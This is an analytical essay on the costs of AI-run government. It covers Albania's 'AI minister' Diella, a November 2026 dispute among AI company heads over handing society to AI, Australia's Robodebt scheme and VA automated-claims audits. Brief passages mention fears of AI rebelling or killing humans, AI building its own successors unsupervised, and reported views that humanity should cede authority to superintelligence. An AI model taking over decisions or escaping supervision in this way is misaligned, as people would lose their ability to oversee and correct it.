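# The costs of an AI-governed order: uncaught errors, encoded bias and stifled innovation

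## What would it mean for AI to govern, and why do some people want it?

An AI authority is an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a set of such systems, whose decisions bind people as a government's do. It might grant or refuse a pension, set a tax bill, award a building contract or, in the extreme case, decide what the tax law should be. No country has an AI authority, but many have automated decision systems, which are software that makes or largely shapes decisions about people. The software ranges from fixed formulas to models that have learned from past cases. Most claims about the costs of an AI authority have to start from the record of these smaller and often much cruder systems.

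*Governing AI Decision‐Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) defines its subject broadly, as any system to which people have partly or fully delegated authority over a decision, however simple or complex the software. Under this definition, the British Home Office's fixed rules for immigration cases count, and so does the machine-learning model that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses to assess risk in claims for universal credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. The broad definition seems right, since a refusal affects an applicant in the same way whichever kind of system is used. It is harder to say how many such systems exist. Of the 87 British government bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey in 2024, 37% had AI in use and some 70% were piloting or planning it. In the Netherlands, the public register lists only 5% of the AI systems that government bodies have reported.

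### Degrees of delegation

People can hand over more or less of a decision to AI, and how much they hand over usually matters more to the person affected than how capable the software is.

When AI advises, a person still makes the decision. In their December 2025 essay *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders give the example of Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge who has turned to AI for second opinions on the plain meaning of words in statutes but still writes the ruling.

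With human review, software sorts, scores or proposes, and an official either has to confirm the result or can overturn it. This review can catch the software's errors, but officials can also fail to use its correct results. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a fraud-detection model that identified sham firms for a tax department. Inspectors visited and confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up on the model's findings.

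In end-to-end automation, no person acts between the application and the decision. This doesn't require advanced technology. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that billed welfare recipients for debts they did not owe, used a simple formula.

In the most extreme case, AI writes the rules. Schneier and Sanders report that the first law written entirely by AI was a 2023 ordinance of the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil. But human councillors still voted on whether to adopt it. A full AI authority would choose the content of a rule, such as who counts as disabled and how much a disabled person should receive, and its choice would be binding.

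These degrees are hard to keep separate in practice. An official who confirms every proposal has little influence on the decisions. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it, makes officials more likely to do this.

Political science has long distinguished politics from administration. In the account that Bullock and colleagues take from Woodrow Wilson's 1887 work, politics settles who decides and who makes the rules, and administration is the many choices and actions that follow. Advice, human review and end-to-end automation can all stay within administration, while an AI that writes the rules has entered politics. But officials have discretion, meaning room for their own judgement, and an official who uses it to settle thousands of hard cases has made policy, so Bullock and colleagues are right to call the two "indistinct". They expect the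 automation of that discretion to be one of the main ways highly capable AI changes the state.

### How far governments have gone

Schneier and Sanders argue that, as of the end of 2025, people are "already being governed *with* AI", but that full government *by* AI is not coming soon. Private insurers in the United States use algorithms to approve and deny treatment, including for about thirty million people on Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. By the end of 2024, a fifth of US state legislative staff said that they used AI, and another two-fifths were considering it. AI has advanced quickly since Schneier and Sanders wrote, so their forecast now holds up less well than their description.

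Albania has made the best-known attempt to go further. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet with an AI-generated "minister" called Diella, which had started that January as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's portal for online services. The Journal reported at the time that Rama promised Diella would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100% corruption-free". Taken literally, this would fully automate one of the government jobs most open to bribery.

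Little in the public record since then matches the promise. The president's decree gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella, as the Tirana Times noted, so a human is still legally responsible for the system. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that there is no public evidence that it has become an autonomous decision-maker. According to an undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), the government had still not fully explained in August 2026 how Diella would oversee tenders. By then prosecutors were accusing senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group, though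 Diella's own development was not among the suspect contracts and nobody had yet been indicted.

Rama has also changed tone. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the prime minister told the UN General Assembly that Albania had not meant to transfer sovereignty from people to machines. Rama argued that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every public decision must still rest on a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held accountable. Diella is still called a minister but mostly guides citizens through forms. In November 2026 the government used the avatar to present a procurement reform by video, but the achievements listed in the script, which JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reprints, are more than 3 million interactions and help in issuing over 160,000 documents.

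### The case for delegation

Suppose somebody built an AI authority, its makers meant well, and it did what they built it to do. This leaves out two dangers. One is that the AI rebels, which worries people in the industry enough that Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "AI could kill all humans" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026). The other is a human tyrant with a perfect bureaucracy. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, but *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) argues that a state run on machines may not. In real life, either danger might well settle whether AI should govern. But other harms would remain even if the machine were well-meaning and obedient, and they are easy to overlook next to these catastrophes.

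On that assumption, the case for handing over decisions is strong. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, attributes the core argument to people around Anthropic. They hold that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, perhaps even unethical. Their favourite comparison is the self-driving car. If autonomous cars are shown to crash less than human drivers, every mile that a person insists on driving carries an avoidable risk, and part of that risk falls on pedestrians and passengers who never agreed to it. A society that keeps human drivers because people enjoy driving, or feel safer doing it, would be accepting avoidable deaths.

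Human officials tire, take bribes, favour people like themselves and leave applicants waiting for months. The fair comparison for a machine is the human baseline, meaning how well people do on the same task, and the case for AI holds if the machine beats it. Pointing out that the machine makes mistakes therefore does not refute this case. If it wrongly refuses two applicants in a hundred where officials wrongly refuse five, keeping the officials means three more wrongful refusals in every hundred, borne by applicants who had no say in the matter. Governments also have more practical reasons for wanting AI. Mark and Morison cite hopes of better services and higher productivity, along with a consultancy's estimate that generative AI will bring the public sector gains worth $1.75 trillion a year by 2033. Such consultancy forecasts deserve some scepticism, but they do influence ministries.

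The comparison with driving is limited because a government's errors are harder to count. Crashes are public and everyone agrees that they are bad, so human drivers and self-driving cars can be compared by their crashes per mile. A wrongful refusal of a benefit looks the same from the outside as a rightful one, and the person refused may never find out that it was wrong. Without a count of such errors, nobody can show that a machine makes fewer of them than people do. A self-driving car also goes where its passengers ask, whereas a government spends much of its time deciding which goals to pursue, among people who disagree. Safety statistics offer almost no support for letting a machine make that choice, even if they support letting it drive.

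### The dispute of November 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies quarrelled publicly over that difference. In early November 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that a cure for cancer was "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to "lose all agency and control and voice in the future" to get it. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

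Neither named a target, but Mills did on 25 November, reporting a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI far beyond human ability) rather than fight to keep control. The report also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. A 2024 essay had suggested an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people, which would mean AI writing rules on a grand scale. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

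Amodei responded the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to claim he thought people should surrender their free will to AI, and that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, both report that he opposes letting AI govern society but distinguishes this from letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. For such tasks, he thinks more autonomy is clearly desirable in many cases because it will save lives, but he would consider slowing or stopping some uses, including AI that builds its own successors without human supervision. He also said rivals were repeating slogans about human control "without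 actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

It is uncertain what Anthropic's staff believe, because the report relies on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and gives no numbers. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, a competitor, told Axios that the view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but that not everyone who holds it thinks the outcome would be good. The phrase "will, and in many cases should" combines a prediction with a wish that some of the people making the prediction don't share. Altman, Wang and Amodei have all publicly rejected a handover of society to AI, and their companies all sell systems that do more and more work without supervision.

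Amodei's distinction is sensible, but it fails where most people deal with the state. Deciding a housing benefit claim is a task with a beginning and an end, but it is also an act of government, because the claimant has to live with the result. If AI completed every such task end-to-end, including permits, tax audits and school places, an elected parliament could still make the laws while machines did nearly all the governing that people experience directly. Ball similarly argues in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that people can be on their way to losing power even if they still vote for their representatives.

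### Why an accurate test can accuse mostly honest people

A minister considering such a step will ask how accurate the system is, but simple arithmetic shows that the answer can mislead badly. Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1% of them cheat. That 1% is the base rate, which is how common something is before anyone tests for it. Suppose also that a test catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants.

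| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest claimants | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The 4,950 are false positives, people whom the test has wrongly flagged. They outnumber the 900 real cheats by more than five to one, so somebody who has been flagged is honest with a probability of about 85%. Yet the test classifies 94,950 people out of 100,000 correctly, and its makers could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. (A test that never flagged anybody would score 99%.)

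If a share *p* of claimants cheat, and the test flags a share *s* of cheats and a share *f* of honest people, then the share of flagged people who are cheats is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is 1%, honest people outnumber cheats by so much that even a small *f* can make most flags wrong. If 10% of claimants cheated, about two-thirds of the people flagged by the same test would be cheats. At 1%, *f* has to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half of the flagged people to be cheats.

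A human investigator with the same error rates would accuse the same proportion of honest people, but no investigator could get through 100,000 files overnight. The harm from these errors depends on how much of the decision is delegated to the machine. If a flag only prompts an official to telephone, 4,950 honest people are inconvenienced by a call, but if it stops the payment, 4,950 honest households lose their income.

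Most such software returns the same answer when given the same file, and its mistakes tend to be systematic errors, which recur in every case of the same kind. A test that mistakes irregular earnings for hidden earnings will flag a seasonal worker this year, next year and on appeal, if the appeal consists of running the test again. If the errors were random, running the test again on the 5,850 flagged people would clear all but about 250 of the honest ones and still flag 810 of the cheats.

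Even a well-meant AI authority could impose three costs. The first is mistakes that nobody catches. The second is bias that becomes entrenched injustice. Bias can enter through a proxy, a seemingly neutral feature such as a postcode that stands in for a protected one such as ethnicity. It can then spread through algorithmic monoculture, in which many institutions make decisions with the same model or very similar ones. This can lead to systemic exclusion, in which every institution a person applies to turns them down. The third cost is the loss of new ideas and free expression. This includes a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or activity for fear of the consequences, and homogenisation, a fall in the variety of ideas, texts or choices across a population.

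## How did one flawed formula produce hundreds of thousands of false debts?

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of a state repeating the same mistake. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services, which ran the country's benefits agency, Centrelink, used a formula to identify people it had supposedly overpaid and demanded the money back. The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion at least, against about 433,000 people. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* gives a figure of 526,000, which probably includes people whose debts were not based on the formula.

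Much of the evidence comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents before reporting in July 2023. Its overview, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted in *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains how the formula worked and how it lasted so long.

### A year's income spread over every fortnight

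Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so someone who loses a job in January can get help that month, however much they earned before Christmas. Claimants reported their earnings to Centrelink each fortnight. Employers reported to the tax office, but they only had to give a total and a period of employment, which could be as vague as the whole financial year. Robodebt compared the two records. If they differed and the claimant did not explain why, the software divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the stated period and treated the result as the person's actual income in each one.

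A casual worker might earn A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, then find no work and claim benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no income while on benefit. If the employer has given the whole year as the period of employment, averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. To keep the numbers round, this example assumes that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

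| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid, correctly | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | not claimed | A$125 |

The worker told the truth and received the right amount, but each of the 13 payments now looks A$425 too high, which adds up to a debt of A$5,525. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to A$6,077.50.

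If the employer had given the exact dates, the same software would have put A$2,000 in each working fortnight and found no debt. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount in every fortnight of the stated period, but many people on benefits don't. In The Conversation article *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, gives the example of students. The academic year and the tax year do not coincide, so a single tax year can mix months of study with months of work. Averaging also tends to overstate income in the fortnights when people receive benefits, because they mostly claim when they are earning less than usual.

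### How claimants came to carry the burden of proof

Human Services had for years matched benefit records against tax records and treated a mismatch as a reason to look more closely. Each year its officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the claimants and, if that did not settle the matter, required employers to supply detailed pay records. They sometimes used averaging, but only in limited circumstances and often with the claimant's agreement that the result matched what they had earned.

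The new scheme covered 866,857 discrepancies from just three financial years. At the old pace, officers would have needed 43 years to review them. The government expected the package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. Savings that large were possible only if staff did almost no work on the cases.

So the department reversed the burden of proof, and the tax office figure now stood unless the claimant could disprove it. Officers had once used their legal powers to get pay records from employers, but now claimants had to find the records themselves, going back as far as five years. The department's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some claimants did not want a former boss to learn they had been on benefits.

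Many people never responded. The department wrote to former claimants at old addresses, or through online accounts they had stopped checking. The scheme's designers left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In pilots in 2015 only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that it would average most people's incomes. People who did respond could also have their income averaged. The website asked them to confirm their employer and their earnings for the period. Many did so because the yearly total was right, and the software then averaged that total without warning them.

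By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so these people could not easily have found the mistake even if they had known to look for one.

The Royal Commission found that the department went from a limited release involving about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notifications a week in September 2016. Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year. The department collected the debts by cutting current benefits, keeping tax refunds and hiring debt collectors. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) tells of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse who had just finished maternity leave in 2017 when Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account, even though she had agreed to a payment plan. The money was equivalent to six months' wages, and she could not afford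 medical care for her sick daughter.

### Who knew that it was unlawful

The government received correct legal advice before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that the law required officials to use actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015 Human Services told ministers in a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February. But by 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging, and stated that no legislation was necessary and that the method of assessing income would not change.

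Deceit is part of the explanation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew averaging was central to it. The report did not find that he meant to mislead the ministers on Cabinet's expenditure committee, and accepted that he may have come to share colleagues' view that no new law was needed.

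Once the letters went out in bulk, the public found the error within months. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister for human services explaining that averaging was producing wrong debts. Journalists were reporting demonstrably false debts and, in one case, a young man's suicide. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017. Instead, ministers insisted that nothing had changed and attacked their critics. In a passage that Beach quotes, the Commission found that Alan Tudge, then minister for human services, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

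The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry that might have ended the scheme. Social Services sent the Ombudsman a new in-house opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the department, had left out the contrary advice from 2014. When the Ombudsman pressed for it, she handed it over but falsely said it concerned a different proposal. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the debts the system raised were accurate, based on the information available. For the next two years ministers and officials cited this report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

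### Why it took until 2019 to stop

Claimants could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and a number of them won. Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove that someone had earned the money, and so could not prove a debt. After each loss, Human Services recalculated that claimant's debt but went on averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal, although its own rules suggested that it should, and an appeal might have produced a ruling that applied more widely. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other claimants were unlikely to learn of them.

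In 2018, a ruling that relied on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, prompted Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. That August, the firm sent draft advice that averaging was unlawful. The department never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

The government changed its position only after challenges in the Federal Court. In the first of two cases, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging had no legal basis. Human Services recalculated the applicant's debt to zero, hoping to end the case without defending the method before a judge. It also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. In September, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged data could not prove a debt without further evidence of a steady income over exactly the relevant period. On 19 November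 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone. Soon afterwards it settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that such data could not establish a debt.

Each of these routes dealt with one debt at a time, but the same flawed rule was behind all of them. The department could keep using the rule by conceding to the few people who challenged their debts, which helped those people but not the hundreds of thousands of others.

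### Refunds, compensation and harm

In May 2020 the government promised to refund every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. According to the Royal Commission, it repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion, a figure that probably includes the repaid ones. A person whose debt was unlawful could still owe money. Beach describes people whose recalculated debts were at least as large as the sum the government had taken from them. Nobody has established how many of the original debts a proper check would have confirmed.

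A class action, in which people sue as a group, led to a first settlement in November 2020, with a headline figure of A$1.2 billion. nestegg's *Robodebt class action settles for $1.2bn* shows that most of this was refunds the government had already promised and debts it would no longer pursue. Only A$112 million was compensation, which people received in September 2022. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* describes these payments as similar to the interest people could have earned on the money.

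The inquiry then revealed documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, which supported the much more serious claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, called it the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so much of it is money the government was never owed. The proposal that went to Cabinet had projected that the scheme would produce gross savings of A$1.1 billion.

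Money is a poor measure of the harm done by Robodebt, which the inquiry called "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Information Age reports from the inquiry that people took out loans or drained their pension savings to pay debts they did not owe. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that mothers gave evidence about children who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Beach accepted that many documented deaths are connected with the debts, and the new settlement allows people who were close to the dead to claim for psychiatric illness.

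### Payments and accountability in 2026

The Federal Court approved the second settlement on 23 June 2026, and about 125,000 people have registered for a share. Those who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Others can receive A$1,000 if they show the debt harmed them. People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. As of 21 October, Services Australia expected fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and individual ones from mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). Some victims will therefore wait more than a decade after their first letter. The firm that funded part of the litigation has gone to the appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

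Nobody faces prosecution as a result of the Royal Commission's corruption referrals. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate, according to The Nightly's *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*. The NACC later investigated, and in March 2026 it found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, including Morrison. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that it did not refer the two to prosecutors because their key admissions are not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal advice had changed. Morrison (2026), in *Statement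 regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says the NACC's investigation clears him of misleading Cabinet.

The government accepted all the inquiry's recommendations, at least in principle. But Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes. The fear of a repeat still affects policy. Tse (2026) reports in *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations* that the treasurer confirmed a pause in sending tax office letters about unpaid pension contributions in November 2026, after reports likened the letters to Robodebt. The tax office disputes the comparison.

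### What a crude formula can show about automated authority

Robodebt was not AI. It didn't learn from data or make predictions, and its central calculation was a division. Officials designed it, hid its lack of a legal basis and kept it running after others had explained what was wrong. Nataliya Ilyushina, quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, blames people's poor judgement about what the machine could do, not the machine. That seems right, though perhaps too kind to officials who had read the legal advice. The case also fits badly with the assumption that a system's makers mean well, since honest officials might have stopped the scheme in 2015.

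The episode is relevant to an AI authority mainly because its errors had a common cause. Suppose a department decides 400,000 cases, each with a 5% chance of a mistake. If officials make mistakes independently, about 20,000 decisions will be wrong, almost certainly give or take a few hundred. Suppose instead that one rule decides every case, and there is a 5% chance that the rule is wrong for all of them. The expected number of errors is still 20,000, but the actual number is either zero or 400,000. A buyer of such a system would probably ask about the average error rate, which is 5% either way.

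Real cases fall between these extremes. Officials share training, instructions and prejudices, so their mistakes are never fully independent, and averaging was harmless for people with steady pay. But a human office can repeat a mistake only so fast. A bad instruction to the old compliance team could have caused errors in 20,000 files in a year, and its officers would have been speaking to the people concerned. Robodebt could repeat the same mistake for 20,000 people in a week, mostly without a conversation. More capable software would have the same problem if it also applied one policy to everyone and left them to prove it wrong.

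A shared error can at least be easier to undo. Because a single method produced the debts, the government could identify the people affected and pay most of the refunds by late 2020, within months of deciding to do so. If thousands of officials had made unrelated mistakes, someone would have had to reopen every file. But repairs can't begin until someone in authority admits the error, and in this case that took more than five years from the first legal warning.

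## Why do wrong automated decisions go unnoticed?

The public found Robodebt's error within months because the scheme sent people bills, and many of them knew they owed nothing. Most wrong decisions are harder to notice. People seldom complain about errors in their favour, and people wrongly refused often don't appeal. When a system turns applicants away, nobody sees what would have happened if it had accepted them. Agencies may also check automated decisions less carefully than human ones.

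Some of the best evidence comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays benefits to veterans and their families. VA has automated part of this work, and its independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), has audited the results several times.

### Errors that nobody reports

A person who receives money by mistake may not realise it, and has little reason to report it if they do. Nieberg (2026), in *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims*, describes a family that applied for benefits after a veteran died in 2023. VA's software approved payments totalling $22,692 two days later, which the family probably took as a sign of unusually good service. The inspector general found the approval wrong because hypertension (high blood pressure) and pulmonary hypertension are different conditions, and only a medical opinion could have linked them.

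VA rarely asks for overpayments back. When the mistake is VA's own, the department usually absorbs the loss, according to Hillan Sosa, a lawyer who spoke to WFDD (2026). This is much kinder than Robodebt, but it also means that people who are overpaid have little reason to send the angry complaints that might expose the faulty rule.

People who are wrongly refused have a reason to complain, but they first have to recognise the mistake and then find the time and energy to fight it. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 100 of those 1,000 appeal and 80 win, counting overturned decisions gives an error rate of 0.8%, when the true rate is 10%.

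VA's automated burial claims show how little information people may get when software refuses a claim. VA OIG (2025) estimated that 10,300 of 12,500 such claims contained an error, and that about 2,000 of them underpaid survivors, by $1.9 million in total. The software handled most burial and plot allowances correctly but lacked adequate rules for the cost of transporting the body, and it prematurely denied an estimated 4,000 transport claims. According to MeriTalk, some letters gave no decision on transport at all, so the survivors had no decision to appeal. One surviving spouse had ticked "no" for transport on the form but enclosed a receipt that included $735 for it. A clerk would probably have noticed the mismatch, but the software paid the other allowances without referring the claim to a person or telling the spouse about the box.

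Some wrong refusals are easy to spot because the explanation clearly doesn't fit the applicant. *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reports the case of Paul Rushing, an Army veteran whose denial letter mentioned medical problems unrelated to his own. Rushing concluded that somebody had pasted in text from another veteran's letter. A more capable system would presumably write a letter that fitted the applicant's file, and a wrong refusal is harder to spot when its explanation is plausible.

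### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a bank's model approves 600 of 1,000 loan applicants, and 570 of them repay. The model seems to be right 95% of the time. But the bank never learns whether the 400 people it refused would have repaid. If 300 of them would have, the model was wrong about three-quarters of its refusals, and the bank's figures would be the same. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the model's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A new model trained on the bank's records would have the same problem.

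The bank could lend to a random 20 of the people it would normally refuse. If 15 of them repaid, it would have good reason to suspect it was turning away many reliable borrowers. But such experiments cost money, and they are much harder to defend when the decision is about releasing a prisoner or leaving a child with a violent parent.

Human decision-makers face the same problem, but their inconsistency helps a little. A lenient loan officer approves some applicants whom a strict one would have refused, so the bank can see whether they repay. If one model with one threshold replaces all the officers, the bank no longer gets this information.

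Wrong decisions are hardest to detect when they depend on predictions. An auditor can reopen a widow's file and work out whether she qualifies for a pension, because that depends on facts that already exist. But if a bank refuses a loan because it predicts the applicant will default, nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### Why a second check has to be independent

Agencies often respond to concerns about errors by adding another check, but how much this helps depends on whether the new check misses the same errors as the first. Suppose a process produces 1,000 wrong decisions and a checker misses 10% of them, so 100 get through. A second checker that independently misses 10% catches 90 of those, leaving 10, or 1% of the original errors. Running the first check again catches none of the 100, since it misses the same cases every time.

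The share of errors that gets past both checks is *m* × *c*, where *m* is the share the first check misses and *c* is the chance that the second check also misses an error the first one missed. *c* is the second checker's ordinary miss rate, here 10%, if the two checks are independent, and 100% if they are identical. Two checkers with the same training and instructions will fall in between. If *m* is 10% and *c* is 50%, for example, 5% of errors survive, five times as many as if the checks were independent.

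A project that VA started in December 2021 shows how a check can fail. Software collected blood pressure readings and medications from the records of veterans seeking more compensation for hypertension, and put them on a summary sheet for the official deciding the claim. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) found missing or wrong readings on these sheets. VA's internal reviewers had examined some of the same sheets and reported 100% accuracy. The project's leaders couldn't explain the discrepancy, though one suggested that the reviewers, who normally checked the work of regional offices, lacked expertise in automation. A contractor later found deficiencies on every sheet it examined.

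The inspector general also judged 16 of 60 decisions in the project inaccurate, mainly because the project had given its staff guidance that differed from VA's manual. VA's ordinary quality reviews had covered only three of the project's 183 claims and found no errors. That is weak reassurance, because if 27% of the decisions were wrong, as in the inspector general's sample, three random checks would find no errors about 39% of the time.

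### Death benefits granted without a human

VA pays a monthly benefit to the survivors of veterans who died of an injury or illness connected with their service. Since 2020 it has used software to decide some of these claims. The software extracts data from death certificates and application forms, applies fixed rules and, if the claim passes, writes the decision, authorises the payment and sends the letter. It passes any claim it cannot grant to an official, so it never refuses anybody by itself. That is a sensible safeguard against wrongful refusals, but it means that any mistake the software makes about whether someone qualifies is a wrongful approval, and few people report an error in their favour.

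VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (April 2026) examined grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. The reviewers randomly sampled 160 of them, half involving hypertension because early tests had suggested more mistakes there, and weighted the results to represent an estimated 8,100 decisions.

| Problem | Sample of 160 | Estimate for about 8,100 decisions |
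|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | at least 8,000 |
| Decision lacked the full written explanation then required | 159 | at least 7,900 |
| Letter left out findings in the claimant's favour | 145 | at least 7,000 |
| Internal summary listed information in the wrong order | 134 | about 6,500 |
| Improper payment | 9 | at least 190 |

Nearly every decision therefore had at least one legal or procedural deficiency, but the inspector general found that the evidence supported most of the grants, and listing disabilities in the wrong order on an internal form doesn't cost anyone money. The improper payments matter more. The reviewers published a cautious lower limit of "at least 2 percent" because they had found only nine cases. Their central estimate, which has a wide margin of error in both directions, was 418 decisions (about 5%) and $6.7 million, compared with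 the reported minimum of $2.7 million. These sums include underpayments, such as a missing allowance for survivors who need a caregiver.

Some of the paperwork failures also make other errors harder to find. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, so a claimant could not tell whether the software had read anything else. Findings in a claimant's favour normally bind officials who later review the case, so a widow who doesn't know about them may not know what she can rely on in a dispute.

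VA disagreed in part, saying that the automated decisions met all legal requirements and that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings. But in 2025 its staff had accepted the reviewers' findings on evidence and on favourable findings. They also said that human claims processors often skipped the full written explanation. After hearing the preliminary results in March 2025, VA removed the requirement for a full explanation from its manual for all survivor benefits decisions, automated or not. This fixed the deficiency by changing the standard, though the change may well have been reasonable, since short explanations are often enough.

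VA's quality checks missed most of these problems because VA used a separate, weaker checklist for automated claims. The checklist for human work covered the evidence, the reasoning and the law. The automated one mostly checked whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right result. VA defended the difference by saying that the human checklist checks for "human variance that does not exist" in automation. Software does apply fixed rules more consistently than people do, but checking that it followed its rules cannot reveal a fault in the rules. In April 2020, a VA analyst reported that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate. VA closed the report that month without changing anything, and the inspector general later found the same fault in cases from 2023 and 2024, and similar errors in 20 more from autumn 2025.

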